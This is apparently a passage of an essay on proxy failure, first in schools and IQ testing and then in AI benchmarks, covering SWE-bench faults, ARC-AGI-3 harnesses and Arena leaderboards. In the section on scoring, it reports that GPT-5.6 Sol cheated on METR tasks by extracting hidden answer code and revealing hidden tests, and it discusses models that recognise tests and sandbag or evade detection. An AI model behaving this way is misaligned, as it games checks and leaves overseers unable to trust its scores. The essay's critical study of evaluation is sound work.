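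These results describe the limit as scores grow without bound, but a 50-question test has a maximum score. They still matter in practice if errors behave like a heavy tail over the range that people select from. This is hard to check, because separating the error from the score requires another measure of ability. Kwa and colleagues also admit that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice.

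In several of these examples, mild selection helps but extreme selection does not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about artificial agents that maximise an imperfect description of what people want. Unless the description contains an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising it. But for any amount of information, there is some description that improves on the present situation when an agent with limited enough capabilities maximises it. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The theorem shows that such a description exists, but not that people could find it or know when to stop.

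### Proxy failure

The mathematical models take a proxy's error as given, but people in schools and offices look for ways to produce it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes what drives them to do so, starting with an example from Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared plague paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

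John and colleagues call the general pattern "proxy failure". A regulator has a goal, such as fewer rats, and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for it. The researchers argue that this puts pressure on the proxy to drift away from the goal if agents' results on the proxy have consequences for them and the system is complex enough to offer ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well.

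A school might introduce a vocabulary test of 50 French words, hoping that pupils will read more. Reading novels improves both their French and their scores. Practising conversation improves their French but not their scores, and memorising the 50 words improves little except the score. Because memorising is the quickest way to a high score, the teacher may take time from both reading and conversation. The pupils could then end up with worse French than if there had been no test.

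A proxy can fail without anyone intending it. John and colleagues give the example of drug addiction, where the proxy is dopamine, which helps the brain estimate how valuable an action is. Drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them. Including addiction broadens the theory but makes it harder to test, since almost any habit that harms someone could then count as proxy failure.

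Regulators can rarely avoid proxies because they often can't observe the goal, can't foresee every way of reaching a high score, and need a single ranking to choose between options. John and colleagues give several reasons why a proxy may not fail. If agents all inflate it together, as with school grades, it can still indicate who is better. Some animal signals can't be faked because they physically depend on the quality they indicate. Outside pressure on the regulator also helps. A company that rewards useless work may lose business to competitors, while a public institution can continue doing so for years. John and colleagues expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

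They pay less attention to what the agents want. If the residents of Hanoi had wanted to get rid of the rats as much as the officials did, counting tails might have worked reasonably well. A regulator could therefore do more good by finding people who share the goal than by looking for a better proxy.

### Proxies that people can read

A proxy has to be simple enough for people to understand and act on, a quality that John and colleagues call legibility. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that making a proxy legible often reduces its fidelity, or how closely it matches what it stands for. They use validity as an example. Professional standards ask psychologists to combine several kinds of evidence that a test measures its construct, but a statistic about how well the questions agree is much easier to report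 than a theory of the construct. Researchers therefore tend to report the statistic and leave out the theory, a practice Higgins and colleagues call proxy pruning.

In a popular test, people look at photographs of eyes and judge what each person is thinking or feeling. Researchers add up the scores on its 36 items and compare the totals between countries and patient groups. But several studies have found that a single-factor model fits the answers poorly, and in a review of many samples, half the estimates of internal consistency fell below the usual standard.

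A more accurate proxy can still be easy to manipulate when people are rewarded for a better result. A teacher's overall impression of a pupil's French may be closer to the truth than a score out of 50, but parents can't check it, and a teacher who wants a bonus can simply report a better one. Another approach is to make the test so similar to the goal that teaching to the test does no harm. Kentucky tried something like this in the 1990s.

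### Kentucky's state test

Kentucky's 1990 school reforms introduced a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), with cash rewards for schools that improved enough and sanctions for those that declined. The test relied heavily on written answers and portfolios of pupils' work, which its designers hoped would encourage better teaching. Scores rose quickly. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that the latest results showed gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

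In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated how much of this was real learning. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. Kentucky's schools gained nothing from a high NAEP score, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for that test. In the simple model, a programme that raises ability by 0.1 and the state test's own component by 0.9 raises the state score by 1.0 and the national score by only 0.1.

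Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, but Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did not rise. In mathematics, KIRIS scores rose between 1992 and 1996 by about 0.6 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.5 in eighth grade. The gains on NAEP were roughly a quarter as large, so some of the improvement transferred.

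The objection that pupils may have learned things NAEP doesn't cover is fair in general, but weaker here because Kentucky had modelled KIRIS partly on NAEP. Teachers' reports also support Koretz and Barron, and teachers had no obvious reason to play down their pupils' learning. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

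By January 1998, Education Week (1998) had obtained a draft report on the system. The report's writers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the system was changed in a way that would delay teachers' reward money by at least two years. The state's education department still called the report useful and generally supportive.

Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP then rose too, from 212 in 1994 to 218 in 1998. The gain was at first in doubt because the 1998 test had left out some pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This was a reasonable use of the state's test, because scores that exaggerate progress over the years can still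 show how pupils compare in the same year. Reading scores also rose nationally over the period, so the state's reforms can't account for the whole gain. But at least some of Kentucky's later progress in reading appears to have been real.

### Texas, and gains that transferred

Texas had a more conventional state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein et al., 2000) compared its results with NAEP's, mostly for 1994 to 1998. Gains on TAAS were several times as large as gains on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils were rapidly catching up with white pupils on TAAS, but on NAEP the gap was larger and had grown slightly. A state official who saw only the TAAS results would have concluded that the policy was helping the pupils who most needed it.

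Klein and colleagues also found that fourth-graders in Texas had improved more on NAEP mathematics than fourth-graders nationally. Their paper came out shortly before the 2000 presidential election, when Governor George W. Bush of Texas was campaigning on his education record. Critics pointed to a RAND study from earlier that year by David Grissmer and colleagues, which ranked Texas among the states with the largest NAEP gains between 1990 and 1996. The two studies covered different years and subjects, and they don't contradict each other, because Texas pupils could have learned more than pupils elsewhere while TAAS greatly exaggerated how much.

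As president, Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which required every state to test its pupils and hold schools responsible for the results. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared NAEP trends in states that already did this with trends in states where the law introduced it. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with no similar improvement in reading. This is better evidence of real gains than any state's own scores, because NAEP was not the test that schools had to pass. It also suggests that pressure to raise test scores can improve what the test measures, although a state's own scores won't show by how much.

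If scores rise faster on a state test than on NAEP, something failed to transfer, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was effort, memorised questions or skill at a particular format. Pupils have no reason to try hard on NAEP because it doesn't count, so if teachers persuade them to make more effort on the state test each year, its scores will rise faster even without any special preparation.

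### Retaking intelligence tests

People who take an intelligence test twice usually score higher the second time. Hardly anyone thinks they became more intelligent in between, but the gain raises the same question as the Kentucky scores. In 2007, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues tried to answer it using the general factor, *g*. If retaking a test improved only general ability, scores should rise most on the subtests with the highest loadings on *g*.

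A meta-analysis combined 64 studies with 26,990 participants. After corrections for statistical errors, it found a correlation of −1.00 between a subtest's *g* loading and its score gain, so the subtests that depended most on *g* gained the least. The paper concluded that the gains contained no *g* and would not generalise to other tests or to work.

The conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their scores rise by 12, 13 and 14 points. The correlation between loadings and gains is exactly −1. But a rise of 10 points in general ability would add 8, 7 and 6 points to the scores, and gains of 4, 6 and 8 points in test-specific skills would account for the rest. A perfect negative correlation is therefore compatible with a large gain in general ability. The psychologist Conor Dolan and others have criticised correlating loadings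 with differences for similar reasons, and prefer to fit the whole factor model to both sets of scores.

Te Nijenhuis and colleagues also examined a training programme in South Africa that taught people how to approach Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles. After the training, the items loaded less on *g*. A plausible explanation is that an untrained person has to work out what kind of rule governs the pattern, while a trained person can try the rules they have learned. If so, the training changed what the test measured as well as raising the scores. That couldn't happen in the simple model, where the programme only adds a fixed amount to each part.

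### IQ scores across generations

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries by about three points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Flynn thought the trend could not be taken at face value, because it would imply that an average person from a century earlier would score about 70 by modern standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability.

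In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested whether the scores had kept their meaning by checking for measurement invariance between generations. They analysed five data sets, on Dutch adults, Danish conscripts, Dutch secondary pupils, Dutch children and Estonian children. The generations they compared were ten to about sixty years apart.

Invariance did not hold in any of the five. Some subtests had become easier or harder relative to the abilities they were supposed to measure, so those abilities alone could not explain the gains. Changes in how people take tests may be part of the reason. Olev and Aasa Must later found that Estonian pupils guessed more often in 2006 than in the 1930s, which can raise a score if the test doesn't penalise wrong answers.

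The gains may still have been valuable despite these results. Flynn pointed out that scores had risen most on puzzles like Raven's and on questions about what two things have in common, and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. He thought that schooling and modern work had made people better at classifying things and reasoning about abstract rules, which is a real improvement even if it isn't a rise in general intelligence. On this view, part of what a factor model treats as specific to a subtest is a skill worth having. Much of the Flynn effect could then count as progress in abstract reasoning, though it would be a source of error for anyone trying to measure *g*.

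## How benchmark scores and AI capability come apart

A rise in IQ scores can reflect better reasoning, changes in how people take tests, or both. A rise in a language model's benchmark scores is also ambiguous, and it has more possible explanations.

To measure a model's capability with a benchmark, someone has to choose tasks that represent the capability, collect questions, and connect the model to them through a harness (the software, prompts, tools and budget it works with). They then have to mark the answers and decide which results to publish. Any of these steps can change the published score even if the model stays the same.

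### Choosing the tasks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers design benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small OpenAI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those by hand and accepted 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

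| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Took all their questions from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
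| Took some of their questions from such data | 27.0% |

Even when authors gave a definition, it was contested in almost half the cases. Data chosen for convenience can also bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. A benchmark made of AIME questions can't measure how well a language model handles larger numbers, which are harder for such models.

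These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It records only what authors wrote, so a benchmark could be sound even if nobody argued that it was.

Even careful benchmark authors tend to choose tasks that a program can mark. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks. People at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether they did it well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has acknowledged this problem in its own software tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways these tasks differ from real work, which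 includes automatic scoring, no other agents to work with or against, and few limits on resources.

Benchmarks favour tasks that can be marked automatically, and automatic marking also makes a task easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, so they need a way to tell which attempts succeeded. The tasks in benchmarks are therefore likely to be those on which models improve fastest, which makes this bias worse than an ordinary gap in coverage.

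In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

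Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument from data OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. He concludes that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is closer to what employers care about, but it has a selection problem too, because staff choose which tasks to give the models.

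### Faulty questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of software engineering after OpenAI published it in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests it is not shown. OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and kept 500.

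OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required details the problem description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other name failed. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. In one problem, the description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

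The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were the ones that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solves all of them and none of the faulty ones will score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress may have slowed because few of the remaining unsolved problems could be solved fairly.

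The other fault was contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test's questions or answers. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not specified in the problem description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems account for up to 6.2 percentage points of the model's score.

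OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's reference number, recited the description and the original fix. These are the most striking cases. They show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points each gained from memory.

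The two faults affect the score in opposite directions. Faulty tests lower a good programmer's score, while remembering the original fix helps a model meet requirements that nobody told it about. A score well above 84% would therefore suggest that the model was remembering the original fixes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

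Leading models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on these tasks in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. We therefore can't correct the score by assuming that models fail every broken task.

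### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long, a process called compaction. These differences affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard result. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

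ARC Prize says the two scores measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

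Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The technology site TNW did too, but its later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still a very large improvement.

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

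| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unpublished | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Opus 5, because the two models played different games and used different harnesses.

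A harness can also solve part of a task for the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score reflected what the harness's builders knew about the familiar game.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are open to every customer, if the tester reports them and their cost. This fits Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, on which reliable success under one good set of conditions is enough. The 99.9% score is then better evidence of what Astra can do, though the 62.7% score is better for comparing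 it with other models.

### Scoring, and what counts as cheating

According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline and squares the ratio. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level instead of 10%. Astra's 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Someone who didn't know the formula might think a model that scored 48% had failed to solve half the games.

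METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on one scoring decision. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes it half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code to reveal the hidden tests.

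| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The 11.3-hour estimate is too low if GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The 270-hour estimate may be too high, because it counts as solved some tasks that the model may have had no idea how to solve. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

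METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so two evaluators with the same tasks and scoring rule could get different results.

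### Deciding which results to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper summarised by Landgrebe and Smith (2026) in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. It also found that the site removed fewer proprietary models than open ones and showed the proprietary models to voters more often, which gave their companies more data to learn from.

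Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and luck moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. This is the same regression effect that made the French school's top scorers look better than they were. Rating the chosen variant on new votes alone would remove this error.

The company could fairly defend trying several versions and releasing the best as ordinary product development, if the variants really differ and the public gets the one that won. But collecting new votes won't help if the winner is merely the best at pleasing voters, because it will please the new voters too. The public also may not get the winner. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged them.

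Published figures can also change after a model's launch. According to TNW, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. An Anthropic model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the test harness and the run.

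Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called this "benchmaxxing", or repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI disagreed, saying that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, so they are not clear proof of manipulation. But if a score can move by nearly ten points, it can't support a claim that one model beats another by five. Chen suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help whether or not the scores were manipulated.

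Outside evaluators don't fully solve this problem, because they often depend on the developer for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Scores that are too low

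Most of these problems can make a model look worse as well as better. Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. Evaluators who do this badly will underestimate the model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A developer has an incentive to find such mistakes only when they lower its own scores, so outsiders should check that the settings it prefers are available to ordinary users.

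A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. In principle, a model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. Its score would then reflect how it acts when it thinks it is being tested. Better prompts might not help, because the model could recognise those tests too.

A falling rate of detected cheating, like a rising benchmark score, can have more than one cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported other misconduct. METR may become more concerned if later models seem much better behaved, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

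### Whether scores measure the optimisation

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, replied in October 2026 to people who cite rising benchmark scores as evidence against them. They argue that developers now optimise for benchmarks by training on public data that includes the questions, reporting results selectively and tuning models to please the raters. As a result, the score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself". They add that a fixed set of questions can't show how a model will handle a different kind of problem.

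Landgrebe and Smith concede that a compromised test doesn't prove the capability is absent, and that models still improve, though less, on tests that resist contamination. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They contrast scores of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, but models reached 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro within eight months. OpenAI's audit makes that figure doubtful too, so neither the low score nor the high one settles how capable the models are.

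They treat optimisation and capability as alternatives, but training can raise both at once. In the simple model of the French test, a programme raised ability by one amount and the test-specific component by another. To measure each part, researchers need questions the developers could not have optimised for.

One way to check a benchmark is to build a new test by the same method. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition systems. The systems kept almost the same order despite years of optimisation on the original test, but their accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, so the original scores had overstated how well the systems handled unfamiliar images. Language models may be harder to compare, because they may have seen a test's answers in training, some more than others. Bean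 and colleagues note that scores also drop significantly on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, and they think such contamination is the likely reason.

Another approach is to keep the questions secret. With ARC Prize's own harness, the scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Memorising the public games could not have produced this gain, which is strong evidence that the scores reflect more than exposure to the answers. But developers knew what kind of game to expect and could have trained their models on similar ones.

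The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, it only tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks the pattern fits training on similar puzzles, while ARC Prize credits better reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right.

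GPT-6 Astra's results were also uneven. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis initially gave it 61 on a general index, the same score as the model it replaced. Astra made fewer false statements on a knowledge benchmark and did better at long office tasks, but did worse at scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The firm rebuilt the index the next day with harder tasks and more private questions, so later scores can't be compared with the 61.

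Landgrebe and Smith are right that a benchmark score alone can't show how much of it is due to capability and how much to optimisation. The private tests suggest that both have contributed to recent models' gains. None of this evidence shows that the share due to optimisation is growing, which they imply with the word "increasingly".

### Ranking models and claiming a capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a benchmark score can support with a short formula:

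M(F) ∧ A → I

The conclusions researchers can draw from models' benchmark scores depend on what else they assume. If the test questions are independent of the models, come at random from one source and are numerous enough, the scores show roughly how each model would do on more questions from that source, so researchers can compare the models on questions of that kind. To conclude that a model is good at image classification in general, they also have to show that its results carry over to other sets of images, and that these sets cover what people mean by image classification.

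Errors that affect every model equally can leave a ranking intact. If all models fail the same 82 faulty problems on SWE-bench Verified, their scores are too low but their order is right. If one model remembers the answers to 31 of those problems and its rivals don't, the order may be wrong too. The two kinds of claim therefore need different evidence:

| Step | To rank two models | To claim that a model has a capability |
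|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Both models attempt the same tasks. | The tasks represent the whole capability. |
| Questions | Faults and leaked answers affect both models equally. | The questions are sound and new to the model. |
| Harness | Both use the same harness, or each uses its best one at a stated cost. | The harness brings out the model's ability without doing the task for it. |
| Scoring | The same rule applies to both. | The rule counts only what the claim means by success. |
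| Reporting | Both developers had the same number of tries. | The developer reports every try. |

A difference in scores also supports a ranking only if it is larger than chance would likely produce. Suppose one model solves 80% of 500 problems and another solves 83%. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be luck. Comparing the models problem by problem is usually more precise, because both face the same hard problems. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any such analysis.

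Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another at a task without settling broader claims about capability. ARC Prize's Standard scores are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at learning unfamiliar puzzle games. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize also said that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark", and the Provider Adapter results support this. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Showing that Astra has that ability would require testing it on skills other than playing games with fixed rules and a definite goal.

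## What the units of capability indices and time horizons mean

A sound ranking of two models doesn't show how much better the higher-ranked one is, which we need to know to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. People asking that question usually look at one of two graphs. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The best models' scores have risen in a roughly straight line that gets steeper in 2024. The other shows METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

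### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark can only separate models within a limited range. Two weak models may both score 0% although one is much better, and two strong ones may both score 100%. Educational testers had a similar problem with students who sat different exams, and developed item response theory to compare them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to language models with this equation:

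score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's steepness, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two are 3 units apart. Near the top of the curve, a small rise in score reflects a larger gain in capability than the same rise would near the middle. Going from 88% to 95% takes 1 unit of capability, the same as going from 27% to 50%.

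A steeper benchmark separates models over a narrower range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so the analyst looks for the values that together best reproduce all the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose that α is 1 for every benchmark, and that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark where a newer one scores 88%. The newer model is 2 units ahead. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the latest one scores 50%, a gap of 1 unit. The latest model is therefore 3 units ahead of the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.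 The analyst can also use the overlap to estimate steepness. If two models score 27% and 50% on one benchmark, but 12% and 50% on another, the second benchmark is twice as steep.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and chose the values that minimized the squared errors. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which also give a range of plausible values for each model. Neither method uses release dates or training compute, so neither forces the index to rise steadily over time.

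The scores don't determine the zero of the scale or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves the differences unchanged, and multiplying every C and D by 10 while dividing every α by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the zero and the unit by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, absolute values are therefore meaningless, but the scale is linear. Epoch is thus claiming that the ECI is an interval scale, on which a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

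### An exponential version of the same index

The scores cannot establish that claim. Replace each capability C with K = exp(C), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power C. Replace each difficulty D with E = exp(D) in the same way. The equation becomes

score = Kᵅ / (Kᵅ + Eᵅ)

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Here are four models on a benchmark where α is 1, D is 0 and E is therefore 1:

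| C | K | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |

If a developer released these models a year apart, C would grow by 1 unit a year, while K would grow exponentially. More data could not show which description is right, because any score that fits one also fits the other.

Neither version is obviously more natural. A chess player's Elo rating works like C, so a 100-point lead gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level. Elo ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength that works like K. Doubling that strength doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent.

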